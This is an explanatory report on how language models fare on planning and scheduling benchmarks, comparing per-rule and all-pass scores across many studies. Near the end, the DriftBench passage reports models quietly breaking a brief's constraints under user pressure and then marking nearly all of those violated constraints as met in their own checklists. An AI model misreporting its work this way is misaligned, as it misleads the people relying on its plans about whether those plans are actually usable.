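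Reasoning effort greatly affects performance on both kinds of problem. Jeon and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 logic grids, nurse rosters and job-shop schedules in its standard mode, in the standard mode with an instruction and an example for working step by step, and in its thinking mode.

| Problems | Standard | Step by step | Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic grids, all | 24.4% | 35.4% | 73.2% |
| Logic grids, largest class | 0.0% | 3.2% | 58.4% |
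| Nurse rosters, all | 15.8% | 51.0% | 86.0% |
| Nurse rosters, hardest quarter | 0.0% | 14.4% | 77.6% |
| Job-shop schedules, best possible | 11.0% | 30.0% | 77.0% |

In thinking mode, the model did better on the rosters than on the grids, so scheduling is not inherently hard for it. Comparing one model's grid score in thinking mode with another's scheduling score in standard mode would be badly misleading.

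The reasoning setting may also explain why GPT-5.4 did much worse on PlanBench than GPT-5-mini, a smaller and older model. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, since updated with models from 2026) tested models on four sets of PlanBench tasks described in everyday language. GPT-5.4 alone solved between 7.3% and 49.3% of each set, averaging about 28%. GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6%, and Gemini 3 Flash solved at least 96.8% of every set. GPT-5.4 would hardly have scored so far below GPT-5-mini if it had been reasoning at length. The scores are approximate, because GPT-5-mini also judged the plans by comparing each with a reference answer. When it graded the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the success rates on these sets varied by 6 to 10 points.

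Low effort cannot account for the failures in *ConstraintBench*, however, since the OpenAI models there ran at high effort.

Within each kind of puzzle, larger problems are harder. In thinking mode, GPT-5.4 found the shortest possible schedule for every problem with three jobs and three machines, 73% of those with five of each, 40% with six of each, and none with eight of each. Many of its other schedules were feasible but not the shortest. Size is a poor guide to difficulty across different kinds of problem, though. GPT-5 solved Spanner tasks with hundreds of objects because one routine covers them all, while a crew assignment with far fewer decisions may require the model to balance every worker's hours against everyone else's.

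**Formal wording** removes some chances to misread a rule. A PDDL file defines each action exactly, and the model answers with a list of those actions. Everyday descriptions often leave a convention unstated. La Malfa and colleagues found a trip-planning benchmark whose reference answers count a travel day as a day in both cities. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only for the city of departure, so their plans were marked wrong. The short project durations in *ConstraintBench* may have a similar cause. *Can LLMs Truly Plan?* (2025), a study with 204 travel-planning scenarios, also found that most models planned more accurately from a mathematically structured description. But models can also do well when the rules are in ordinary sentences, as they were when GPT-5.4 solved nurse rosters 86.0% of the time and when Gemini 3 Flash was nearly perfect on PlanBench tasks.

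The form of the answer can also matter. For the job-shop problems, Jeon and colleagues asked only for the order of jobs on each machine, and a program calculated the start times. A model that answers this way cannot cut a step short or let two jobs overlap on a machine. In *ConstraintBench*, the model had to supply the start times itself.

Familiarity probably helps too. Blocksworld, Sokoban and logic grids have been standard examples for decades, so models have seen many solutions and discussions of them, even if the particular tasks are new. Replacing the names with random ones does not fully remove this advantage, because the actions keep the same structure. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini recognised familiar domains in its reasoning. In *ALPSBench*, by contrast, nine models working in unseen domains mostly wrote executable plans, but few of these passed validation against the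 reference version.

Jeon and colleagues greatly improved two small models, LLaDA and Llama 3.1, by training them on 30,000 logic grids. Before the training, the models, each with 8 billion parameters, solved fewer than 1% of the harder grids, partly because they were not used to the answer format. Afterwards, Llama solved 34.6% and LLaDA 78.4%. LLaDA may have done better because it can fill in the cells in any order, while Llama fills in the grid from start to finish. When the researchers also let LLaDA erase doubtful entries and try alternatives, it solved 90.4%, compared with 73.2% for the much larger GPT-5.4.

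## Why can an answer keep nearly every rule and still fail?

Breaking a single rule makes an answer infeasible, so a long list of rules gives a model many chances to fail. In *PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a test with 467 planning tasks, the best model satisfied 92.35% of the requirements on average but met all of them on only 63.17% of the tasks. This gap depends on how many rules there are and on whether the violations are spread over many answers or concentrated in a few.

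### From one rule to all of them

Suppose an answer must keep k rules, and a model keeps each one with probability p, whether or not it keeps the others. The probability that it keeps them all is p^k. With p = 0.95 and k = 20, this is about 36%.

| Chance of keeping each rule | 5 rules | 10 rules | 20 rules | 50 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
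| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

If a puzzle has 20 rules, a model that keeps each rule 99% of the time instead of 95% produces more than twice as many feasible answers. For 90% of its answers to be feasible, it would have to keep each rule about 99.5% of the time.

### Why violations cluster

These figures assume that violations are independent, which they rarely are. With 20 rules and an average of 95%, 100 answers contain 100 violations in total. The number of feasible answers depends on where those violations fall:

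- If every answer has one violation, no answer is feasible.
- If the violations are independent, about 36 answers are feasible, and the other 64 break 1.6 rules each on average.
- If ten answers have ten violations each, the other 90 are feasible.

The share of infeasible answers equals the average number of violations per answer divided by the average number per infeasible answer. For the same average per answer, more answers are feasible when the violations are clustered in a few of them.

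Violations cluster partly because puzzles differ in difficulty, so a model may break many rules on a hard puzzle and none on an easy one. A single decision can also affect several rules. *WorldTravel*, a travel-planning test, gives the example of a missed time slot that makes an entire itinerary impossible. A model may also repeat one misunderstanding throughout a plan, as in the project plans of *ConstraintBench*. At the extreme, a missing answer fails every check.

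Other effects push the feasibility rate below p^k. If a model always keeps 19 rules and never keeps the twentieth, it keeps 95% of the rules but none of its answers is feasible. Conflicts between rules can also spread violations across more answers. For example, a cheaper hotel may bring a trip within budget but require a longer stay than the traveller wants, so plans that keep one rule tend to break the other.

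### TravelPlanner

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made both kinds of score standard in travel planning. Its test has 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days. The model searches a database of flights, restaurants, hotels and attractions, then writes an itinerary. A language model converts the itinerary into a fixed format, which can introduce errors, and a program then checks the result.

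The program checks each plan against eight common-sense rules, such as not repeating a restaurant and staying at least a hotel's minimum number of nights. It also checks the plan against the traveller's requests, which may include a budget, room type, house rules, cuisine and means of transport. Xie and colleagues use "hard constraint" only for the traveller's requests, but a plan fails if it breaks a rule of either kind.

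The micro pass rate, or average-pass, is the number of checks passed divided by the number of checks made, with all plans pooled. The macro pass rate, or all-pass, is the share of plans that pass every check. If one plan passes all ten checks and another passes eight of ten, average-pass is 90% and all-pass is 50%. Xie and colleagues report both rates for each group of rules, and a final pass rate, which is the share of plans that pass every check in all groups.

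In 2024, GPT-4-Turbo had a final pass rate of 0.6%. The rate rose to only 4.4% when the researchers supplied all the necessary information, so that the model no longer had to search. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small Qwen model reached 62.8% after training on tasks of the same kind. All three rows below are for the same 1,000 test requests.

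| Model | Common-sense rules, average-pass | Common-sense rules, all-pass | Traveller's requests, average-pass | Traveller's requests, all-pass | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 63.3% | 2.0% | 10.5% | 5.5% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, information supplied | 80.6% | 15.2% | 44.3% | 23.1% | 4.4% |
| Trained Qwen2.5-7B | 96.9% | 87.4% | 78.7% | 66.5% | 62.8% |

The 62.8% comes from a specially trained model, so it does not show that general-purpose models now do well on this test. Wu and colleagues report a success rate of 11.8% for Kimi K2.5, a much larger model without that training. Building a system around the model can also raise the success rate considerably. *TriFlow* (2025) reports 91.1% on the 180 validation requests using GPT-4o, an older model, in a process that retrieves information, drafts a plan and revises it up to eight times.

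The middle row of the table shows how well p^k predicts the all-pass rate. Eight rules at 80.6% each would give 18%, close to the actual 15.2%. But the rules varied widely in difficulty. GPT-4-Turbo never repeated an attraction, yet it respected minimum stays in only about a third of its plans. Multiplying the eight separate rates gives about 12%. The actual rate was higher because violations clustered slightly in the same plans, which partly offset the effect of the hardest rules. For the trained Qwen model, p^k predicts 78%, and the actual rate was 87.4%.

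A simple program that looked for the cheapest options kept 72.0% of the common-sense rules. At that rate, p^k predicts about 72 fully compliant plans in 1,000, but the program produced none, probably because it broke the same rule every time.

### PlanningBench

*PlanningBench* covers more than 30 kinds of planning, including exam timetables, nurse rosters, deliveries and evacuations. Each prompt contains all the information the model needs, so these are direct answers. Each task has a checklist of requirements, and a language model, gpt-oss-120b, judges which items the answer satisfies. Some checklists also require the best possible plan or an explanation, so all-pass, which means satisfying every item, is stricter than a feasibility rate.

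| Model | Average-pass | All-pass | Items missed in an average failed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, extra-high effort | 92.35% | 63.17% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 84.60% | 58.56% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4, medium effort | 90.03% | 58.09% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.36% | 53.25% | 25% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro, high effort | 84.02% | 44.33% | 29% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, thinking | 80.21% | 37.13% | 31% |

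The last column can be calculated from the other two if average-pass weights every task equally. On that assumption, a typical failed answer from the best model still satisfied about four fifths of its checklist.

GPT-5.4 had almost the same all-pass rate at high and medium effort, but its average-pass was more than five points lower at high effort. It therefore failed about as often at high effort, but its failed answers missed more items on average. Blank answers could produce this pattern, because they miss every item.

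If a model passes each checklist item independently with probability p = 0.9235, it should pass every item 63% of the time on a checklist of just under six items. For two to six items, the predicted all-pass rate is between 62% and 85%, and the best model's actual rate was 63.4%. For 15 or more, the predicted rate is at most 30%, and the actual rate was 40.0%. The all-pass rate therefore falls as checklists get longer, but much more slowly than p^k, the predicted rate for k items.

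This comparison is rough because it uses the same 92.35% for every length and treats each item as one rule. A single item can cover a whole plan. For example, one published checklist requires an answer equivalent to a complete reference schedule. This may be why Gemini 3.1 Pro passed only 62.1% of single-item tasks, although it satisfied 88.36% of items overall.

Zhao and colleagues also sorted the failed answers by their main error. For GPT-5.4 at extra-high effort, 65.5% of failures came from wrong calculations or assignments, 15.1% from omitted requirements, and 11.3% from losing track of how the plan had changed. Formatting errors and missing explanations made up only 8.0%, so most failures were faults in the plan itself.

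One of their examples shows how small such a fault can be. A workshop has six shifts over three days, with room for 12 batches per shift, and six orders totalling 70 batches. The first day's deadlines and raw material allow only 22 batches, so all four later shifts must be full. A model's schedule left one place empty on the second night, although 9 kg of material remained, exactly enough for a batch of the fifth order. The schedule completed 69 batches and delivered five orders on time, but the sixth was one batch short.

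Zhao and colleagues count another violation on the third day, when the schedule used 177 kg of material but only 174 kg arrived. This looks like a grading error, since nothing in the task prevents the workshop from using the 9 kg left over from the day before.

### DeepPlanning

The same gap appears when programs check the answers. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks. The models could look up information with specialised tools. For a trip, they had to write an itinerary timed to the minute, including the drive from the station to the hotel, and add up the costs. For shopping, they had to fill a basket with the right products at the lowest total price, which sometimes meant choosing a more expensive item to qualify for a coupon.

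The travel checks cover 21 points in eight groups, including opening hours, travel times and correct totals. A plan earns one eighth of the common-sense score for each group in which it passes every check. It also gets a personal score of 1 if it meets all the traveller's requests and 0 otherwise. The composite score is the average of the two, and a plan is fully correct only if both are perfect. In shopping, the match score is the share of required products that are in the basket, and only an exact match is fully correct.

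On the project's leaderboard, the order of the top two models on travel depends on the score used. The right-hand column shows how many plans would be fully correct if failures in the eight groups and the personal score were all independent.

| Model | Composite travel score | Fully correct travel plans | Fully correct if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 85.8 | 35.0% | 31% |
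| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 83.2 | 61.5% | 24% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus, without thinking | 81.6 | 26.3% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, thinking | 75.1 | 22.7% | 11% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 72.3 | 18.9% | 10% |

These scores are from version 1.1 of Qwen's *DeepPlanning* leaderboard, published in March 2026. That update revised only the shopping tasks, and GPT-5.2's travel scores are the same as in the original January paper, so the two leading models' scores can be compared. The table does not cover models from late 2026.

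GPT-5.2 has a better composite score because it failed fewer checks on average, but Claude Opus 4.6 produced far more usable plans because its failures were concentrated in fewer plans. Claude's plans that broke a common-sense rule failed in at least 2.9 of the eight groups on average, compared with between 1.4 and 1.9 for GPT-5.2. Some of Claude's runs may have ended without a readable plan, which would fail in many groups at once, but the published scores don't show whether this happened.

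The reversal did not occur in shopping, where GPT-5.2 led on both the match score (88.4 against 85.3) and the share of fully correct baskets (61.4% against 56.2%).

Zhang and colleagues examined 140 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.5, 80 from travel and 60 from shopping. The most common problem was failing to fit separate decisions together, for example by scheduling overlapping activities or missing the cheapest combination of products and coupons. They counted 101 such errors in travel and 52 in shopping. They also found 86 errors in travel and 21 in shopping where the plan conflicted with common sense or with a fact the user had not mentioned, such as booking a flight for four people when only two seats remained. Together, these two types account for 187 errors in the 80 travel runs, an average of more than two per run.

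Some errors were simple slips. In one type, the model found the correct price, say 100 yuan, but wrote 150 in the itinerary.

### When partial credit helps

Developers can use partial scores to find where a model fails. GPT-4-Turbo's separate scores on TravelPlanner point to problems with minimum stays and budgets, which its final pass rate of 4.4% does not reveal. Partial scores can also distinguish between models that never fully succeed. In the original *DeepPlanning* results, neither Seed 1.8 at high effort nor Kimi K2 Thinking produced a fully correct travel plan, but their composite scores were 50.1 and 38.9.

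They can also be useful in training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned more reward. If only perfect plans earn a reward and every attempt fails, the model has nothing to learn from. Wu and colleagues used a Qwen model that produced a fully correct plan 0.1% of the time before they trained it. They first trained it on successful examples, which raised the rate to 19.7%, and then compared several rewards.

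The model scored 62.8% with a reward that gave partial credit and 60.9% with an all-or-nothing reward. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did best with a reward that gave partial credit at first and later counted only complete success (34.9%, against 33.8% for all-or-nothing throughout). On 1,000 test requests, differences this small could be due to chance. Partial credit also lowered the larger model's average score on unrelated question-answering tests from 41.9% to 36.7%. With a reward that counted only whole groups of rules and complete success, it scored 42.9% on those tests.

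Zhao and colleagues had a similar problem with an early set of about 1,000 training tasks, which brought no clear gains and made a model worse at following general instructions. They suspect that the grading was too generous, so the model could earn rewards for meeting individual requirements without learning to make the whole plan work. They later favoured tasks with a clearly defined best solution. Training on 300 of these raised a Qwen model's all-pass rate on TravelPlanner from 28.85% to 46.86%. Because the tasks changed along with the grading, this gain does not show how much the stricter grading contributed.

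### When partial credit misleads

A high average score can mislead someone who intends to follow a plan. A traveller who chose GPT-5.2 over Claude Opus 4.6 for its higher composite score would have received a fully correct itinerary about half as often.

The average share of rules kept can even fall while the number of usable plans rises. In *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (Nimasha, Wijerathne and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o revised its TravelPlanner itineraries to fit the budget. The average for common-sense rules fell from 88.9% to 81.1%, but the final pass rate rose from 25% to 35%. The share of plans that kept every common-sense rule stayed at 35%, so the extra violations were probably mostly in plans that were already unusable. The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper also gives the starting pass rate as 20%.

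A high score on one part of planning can be just as uninformative. *LiveGeo* (2026), a test from November, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 97.1% on judging whether a trip was feasible, but about 19–21% on most measures of the route.

A plan with few violations can still be hard to repair. The missing batch in the workshop needs only one change to an earlier shift, but fixing the one broken rule in the five-seat plan requires moving three of the five people.

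All-pass scores can also be too low if the checklist treats preferences as hard constraints. TravelPlanner rejects an itinerary for visiting the same restaurant twice, just as it would for leaving out the hotel. Many travellers would accept the repeated restaurant, so for them the final pass rate understates how many plans are usable.

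## What makes a model more likely to break a rule?

Language models break more rules when they answer without reasoning first and when a task has more rules to keep. Repeatedly asking a model to improve a plan can also lead to more broken rules. Researchers have shown these effects by changing one condition at a time. A popular explanation, that models produce likely-sounding text rather than text that obeys the rules, has much less support.

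### Answers without reasoning

*SCHEDBench*, the scheduling test from August 2026, reports the lowest feasibility rates of any recent study of direct answers, partly because of how the models were run. Sharma and Sharma used templates to turn 1,132 problems from well-known research collections into ordinary prose. Each of 13 models had one attempt per problem and no tools, and a program checked the schedules. GPT-5.5 produced feasible schedules for 55.9% of the problems and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for 29.5%. The average was 15.2%. GPT-5.4, only seven weeks older than GPT-5.5, came last with 3.7%.

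The models ran at their default settings, and Sharma and Sharma do not list the reasoning effort, which OpenAI describes as guiding how much a model thinks. The default is "none" for GPT-5.4, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, and "medium" for GPT-5.5, according to gu-log's *GPT-5.5 Is Not Just a Model Slug Swap* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI advises anyone who leaves GPT-5.4 at "none" to ask it to think or outline its steps before answering. The *SCHEDBench* prompt instead told every model to begin with the first line of the schedule and include no reasoning. GPT-5.4 therefore had to write down start times straight away, with no working.

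So the 3.7% figure describes GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off, and the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 is partly due to that setting. *SCHEDBench* cannot show how much, because the models differ too. Jeon and colleagues provide better evidence because they compared two modes of the same model. GPT-5.4 solved more than five times as many nurse rosters in its thinking mode as in its standard mode.

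| Problem type | Constraints per problem (average) | GPT-5.5 feasible | GPT-5.4 feasible | Average of 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project scheduling, several ways to do each task | 740 | 56.7% | 1.0% | 17.5% |
| Job-shop scheduling | 696 | 98.1% | 0.0% | 14.5% |
| Project scheduling, one way to do each task | 322 | 22.0% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| University timetables | 157 | 4.8% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
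| Nurse rosters, competition set | 107 | 63.8% | 56.5% | 63.1% |
| Nurse rosters, NSPLib set | 30 | 91.2% | 0.0% | 29.2% |

All but three of GPT-5.4's 42 feasible schedules were competition nurse rosters, where every model did about equally well.

The number of constraints predicts difficulty poorly across these problem types. GPT-5.5 almost always satisfied the roughly 700 constraints in job-shop problems but usually failed with half as many in the simpler kind of project scheduling. But nearly all of the 700 are instances of two rules: the steps of a job must follow their order, and a machine can do only one step at a time.

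Job-shop problems and the simpler project problems have no deadlines, so a schedule that does one task at a time in a permitted order is always feasible, though very slow. The models still broke rules on most of these problems, perhaps because the prompt also asked for the shortest schedule and they tried to run tasks in parallel. Sharma and Sharma did not test this explanation by asking only for a feasible schedule.

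### The same problem in a different order

Sharma and Sharma also wanted to know whether a model keeps the same rules when only the description changes. They took 470 of the problems and wrote each one in several versions with the same numbers, rules and solutions:

- a plain version, with the rules in their original order
- a reordered version, with the rules shuffled
- a renamed version, in which a factory's "Batch Trenton" might become a haulier's "Shipment Bayside"
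- a reworded version, with different sentence patterns
- a version with all three changes

For each answer, they calculated the number of violations per assignment (one entry in the schedule). They then measured how much this rate rose or fell between the plain version of a problem and each changed version.

Any rewrite would change the violation rate somewhat, so they estimated this noise first. For 150 of the problems, they made three versions of each single change with different random seeds, for example three different shuffles of the same rules. They treated the typical difference in violation rate between those versions as noise. A change counted as having a real effect on a model only if it moved the violation rate by clearly more than this.

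| Change to the plain version | Median shift in violations per assignment | Models with a shift above the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Reordered | 0.045 | 5 of 13 |
| Renamed | 0.031 | 0 of 13 |
| Reworded | 0.031 | 1 of 13 |

Reordering had the clearest effect. A shift of 0.045 in the violation rate is about one violation more or fewer in every 22 assignments. Reordering shifted the rate by more than the noise for five models: Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 3.3, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4. These are five of the six lowest scorers on the full test. GPT-5.5's violation rate stayed the same after reordering on at least three quarters of the problems.

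This result is easy to over-read because the noise for reordering comes from comparing one shuffle with another, so it is itself an effect of order. In the five models, moving from the original order to a shuffle made more difference than moving between two shuffles. The original order may be easier to work with, perhaps because it lists the jobs in a regular sequence that the model can follow as it writes. Because the noise for names and wording also comes from comparing new versions, those results show only that going from the plain version to a new one makes about as much difference as going from one new version to another, not that these changes are harmless.

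Shuffling the rules mostly changes which problems a model gets wrong. The shifts include both improvements and deteriorations, and Sharma and Sharma report that the two nearly cancel out, so the test also does not show that shuffled rules lead to more violations overall.

All three changes together lowered the average feasibility rate from 26.1% to 21.5%. GPT-5.5 fell much further, from 395 feasible schedules out of 470 to 289. Project scheduling accounts for 98 of the 106 it lost, while its job-shop results did not change. The published feasibility rates cover only the plain version and the one with every change, so we can't tell from them which change caused the drop. We can't tell from the noise test either, because it uses medians, which don't reflect anything that happens to fewer than half of the problems. I suspect the wording, but this is only a guess, based on the fact that the project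 templates state the order of two tasks in either direction ("A must finish before B", "B cannot start until A has ended"), which makes it easier to read one backwards.

### One more sentence

In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) added a rule to each problem instead of rewording it. They wrote 100 one-sentence constraints for each of two simple planning domains and paired each constraint with a problem. The domains were Blocksworld and one in which the model has to find a coin in a house.

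In one example, the player starts in the kitchen, with a pantry to the east and a corridor to the west, and the coin is in the pantry. The plan is to go east and take the coin. With the extra sentence "You must visit the corridor before the pantry," the player has to go west, come back, go east and then take the coin.

| Model | Blocksworld | Blocksworld with the extra sentence | Coin search | Coin search with the extra sentence |
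|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98% | 59% | 93% | 57% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, thinking | 92% | 48% | 84% | 48% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 91% | 54% | 89% | 49% |
| Qwen3-32B | 61% | 28% | 96% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no thinking | 47% | 8% | 76% | 38% |

Performance fell by roughly half in most cases, and by two fifths for the best model. The table also lists DeepSeek V3.2 with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised its score in all four columns, most of all in Blocksworld.

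The extra sentence clearly caused the drop, but it changed different problems in different ways. Some sentences restrict the moves, as in the corridor example. Others replace part of the problem. One states that all the blocks are on the table, just after the description has put one on top of another, and the model is supposed to accept the later statement. A model that plans from the first description will fail because it misread the task. A few of the new problems have no valid plan, and the prompt asked for a plan without mentioning this possibility. Such cases probably explain only a small part of the drop, since Huang and colleagues describe them as occasional.

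Huang and colleagues found plans that ignored the new rule in the added sentence, and also plans that broke the ordinary rules of the domain. The scores count only whole plans, so they don't show how often each happened.

### Many rules at once

If one sentence can have this effect, a dozen rules should have a larger one. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) measured how fast performance falls as the number of rules grows. The tasks were short pieces of writing rather than puzzles. For example, a model might have to write an essay about renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, without the letter "e", using only words of up to eight letters. Each task combined one to 12 rules from a pool of 36 types, and a program checked every rule.

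With a single rule, the 15 models succeeded about 71% of the time. With eight, they kept each rule about 41% of the time but kept all eight in just 5.7% of the tasks. With 11 or more, they kept every rule in fewer than 2% of the tasks.

| Model | Average-pass, all tasks | All-pass, all tasks | Number of rules at which all-pass first drops below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 64.2% | 7 |
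| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.0% | 49.6% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.1% | 39.4% | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 35.6% | 23.2% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.4% | 12.4% | 2 |

Adding rules gives a model more chances to fail, as the earlier arithmetic with p^k showed, and also makes it worse at keeping each rule. Vasileva found that the average chance of keeping a given rule among k rules is close to 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1), so each additional rule lowers that chance by about 8% of its previous value. The formula came from tasks with up to eight rules and predicted the averages for tasks with nine to 12 rules to within 0.2 percentage points.

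Vasileva describes the failures as nearly independent. For each pair of rules, she calculated a correlation that would be 0 if failing one had no bearing on failing the other and 1 if they always failed together. The mean was 0.067. Even so, 5.7% of the eight-rule tasks succeeded, whereas raising the average success rate per rule, 41%, to the eighth power gives less than 0.1%. The rates differ because the 41% is an average over strong and weak models and over easy and hard rules, so this calculation greatly understates the success of the strong models. Vasileva avoided this problem by calculating the correlations for one model at a time.

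This is good evidence that the number of rules is itself a cause. Vasileva checked whether longer lists happened to contain harder rules, and found no significant difference in the difficulty of individual rules between short and long lists. The evidence is weaker for the longest lists, because about 98% of random combinations contained rules that contradicted each other and had to be discarded. Gemini 3.1 Pro's result also needs some caution, because the model left out the required answer tags more than half the time. The checker then scored its whole response, which may be why its answers tended to pass or fail as a unit.

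A rule's position in the list made almost no difference to how often models broke it. This doesn't contradict *SCHEDBench*, which tested whether reordering the list changes the answer as a whole, rather than whether models break the last rule more often than the first.

Each added rule reduced compliance about twice as much for rules that a model has to track through the entire text, such as an exact number of paragraphs, as for rules about individual words. Asking the model to plan before writing did not help. Letting it correct its own answer, or taking the best of five attempts, allowed one or two more rules before compliance collapsed.

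GPT-5.5 kept hundreds of job-shop constraints, so a limit of six or seven rules does not hold for scheduling in general. In job-shop scheduling, a model can apply the same two rules over and over, whereas writing rules differ and each needs its own kind of attention. A roster with a dozen different policies on rest, skills and fairness is probably closer to the writing tasks, but none of these studies tested that directly.

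### Requests to improve the plan

All the results so far come from a single reply. People often ask for a better version, and the model may then stop following the rules they gave at the start. Kruthof (2026) studied this with a benchmark called DriftBench in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*. The main finding is summed up in the title of an earlier version of the paper, *Models Recall What They Violate*.

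Kruthof wrote 38 briefs for scientific research proposals, each with five to eight hard constraints, such as a limit on resources. Seven models wrote proposals under several conditions. In one, the model gave a single reply. In another, the conversation ran for six turns and the user only said "Continue." In the pressure condition, the user asked for more each time, such as a more novel proposal or an added component. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, to restate the original constraints.

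The models restated the constraints almost perfectly but still departed from them. Kruthof counts a conversation as "knows but violates" if the model's restatement is right and its final proposal stretches or breaks at least one hard constraint. The share of such conversations depends heavily on which model is the judge. It ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B with Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, and from 42.1% to 98.7% with GPT-5.4 as judge.

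In about 91% of the "stretches" that Opus counted, the proposal strained a constraint rather than plainly breaking it, so these figures overstate how often models break rules. Human ratings are a better measure of real violations. Among the 109 proposals they assessed, human raters found at least one violation in 7.7% of the single replies and 36.6% of those written under pressure.

Pressure itself led models to break rules more, apart from any effect of conversation length. Proposals made under pressure scored about a third of a point lower on a four-point scale than those made when the user said "Continue." The two judges disagreed about the level of the scores but agreed closely on how much pressure lowered them. But pressure does not explain every departure. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had already stretched or broken a constraint in 42.1% of its first proposals. The figure rose to 78.9% after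 the first request for changes and then slowly to 86.8%. GPT-5.4 never went above 21.1% in the same test.

The models probably didn't forget the rules, since the conversations were short and the brief was still in the text they could read. In the restatement test, a model could copy out the rules when asked, but this doesn't show that the rules influenced its writing. Reminders clearly helped Qwen3 but made almost no difference for Llama. Kruthof leaves the mechanism open. A model may put the latest request ahead of the original brief, which is sometimes reasonable, since someone who asks for another component may well accept a higher cost. However, the models rarely mentioned the conflict. Their closing checklists included 229 of the constraints that the judge thought they had departed from, and they marked 223 of these as met.

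### Mistakes in the working

A reasoning model's written working can show where an answer went wrong, but an error that appears in many failed attempts did not necessarily cause them to fail. *TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues, 2026) tested whether common errors cause failures. It used six kinds of grid puzzle, including Bridges, where the player joins numbered islands so that each has the right number of bridges and none cross, and Undead, where the player places monsters so that the right number is visible through a set of mirrors. The best model tested, GPT-5-mini at high effort, solved only 24% of the hard puzzles.

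GPT-5-mini labelled the errors in the written working from 750 attempts by DeepSeek V3.2, 455 of which had failed. The most common label was giving up, which applied to 76% of the failures, but this seems to result from earlier trouble, since the model always wrote at least 22,000 tokens before giving up.

Maniparambil and colleagues then tested four errors as possible causes. They gave DeepSeek about the first 15% of a correct solution, inserted one of the errors and let the model continue. If the error matters, the model should solve fewer puzzles than it does from the unaltered start. They tested each error on 300 Bridges puzzles and 300 Undead puzzles.

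| Planted error | Share of failed attempts with this label | Effect on Bridges | Effect on Undead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a wrong path from the first move | 32% | −20.8 points | −11.3 points |
| Making a move that breaks a rule | 4% | −10.6 points | −11.3 points |
| Losing track of the board | 18% | −7.8 points (borderline) | −11.7 points |
| Trying the same failed path again | 33% | no clear effect | no clear effect |

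Moves that break a rule were rare but did a lot of harm, while repetition, one of the most common labels, did no measurable harm. Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that illegal moves are so harmful because the board still looks consistent after one. When the picture of the board disagrees with the list of moves, the model can compare the two and sometimes recover, but it will detect an illegal bridge only if it checks the rules again.

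The experiment shows what happens after a model makes a rule-breaking move, but not why it makes one. It covers only one model and two puzzles, and it does not test several common labels, including a gradual change in how the model represents the puzzle, which appeared in a third of the failures.

The same study found that the layout of a puzzle can matter more than any of these errors. When the grid was written as comma-separated rows of numbers instead of drawn in text characters, the share of Bridges puzzles solved rose by 37 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and 17 for DeepSeek V3.2. On Undead, however, DeepSeek's share fell by 26 points. Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty in Bridges is reading the constraints off the grid. They also gave DeepSeek a program that tracked the board and reported the remaining bridges and legal moves. With the program, DeepSeek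 solved 25 of 50 hard puzzles instead of 20, which fits their conclusion but could easily be chance. Instructions to plan ahead or backtrack did not significantly improve results on hard puzzles.

### Does likely-sounding text win over the rules?

A language model chooses likely tokens, so it seems natural that it would break a rule when the likely continuation is not permitted. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, offer this explanation for their results on the *New York Times* Spelling Bee. Players of this puzzle get seven letters and must find words of at least four letters that use only those seven and include the central one.

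The best model, GPT-5-mini with the largest reasoning budget, gave about 34 words per puzzle. Of these, 88.8% were on the newspaper's list of accepted words, and they covered 68.0% of that list. The models missed some words that people find easy. More than 93% of human players found "data", but across all 28 combinations of model and settings, the models missed it 89% of the time. They did about as badly on "poop" and even worse on "loll" and "illicit". Tuck and Verma argue that such words have unusual letter patterns, so the models assign them low probability and fail to produce them even though they satisfy the rules.

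However, leaving out "data" breaks no rule. To explain violations, the study would need to show that models write forbidden words because those words are likely, and it reports no such analysis. Any evidence would be among the 11.2% of GPT-5-mini's words that were not on the list, but that group mixes words with forbidden letters, nonexistent words and real words that the editors chose to leave out.

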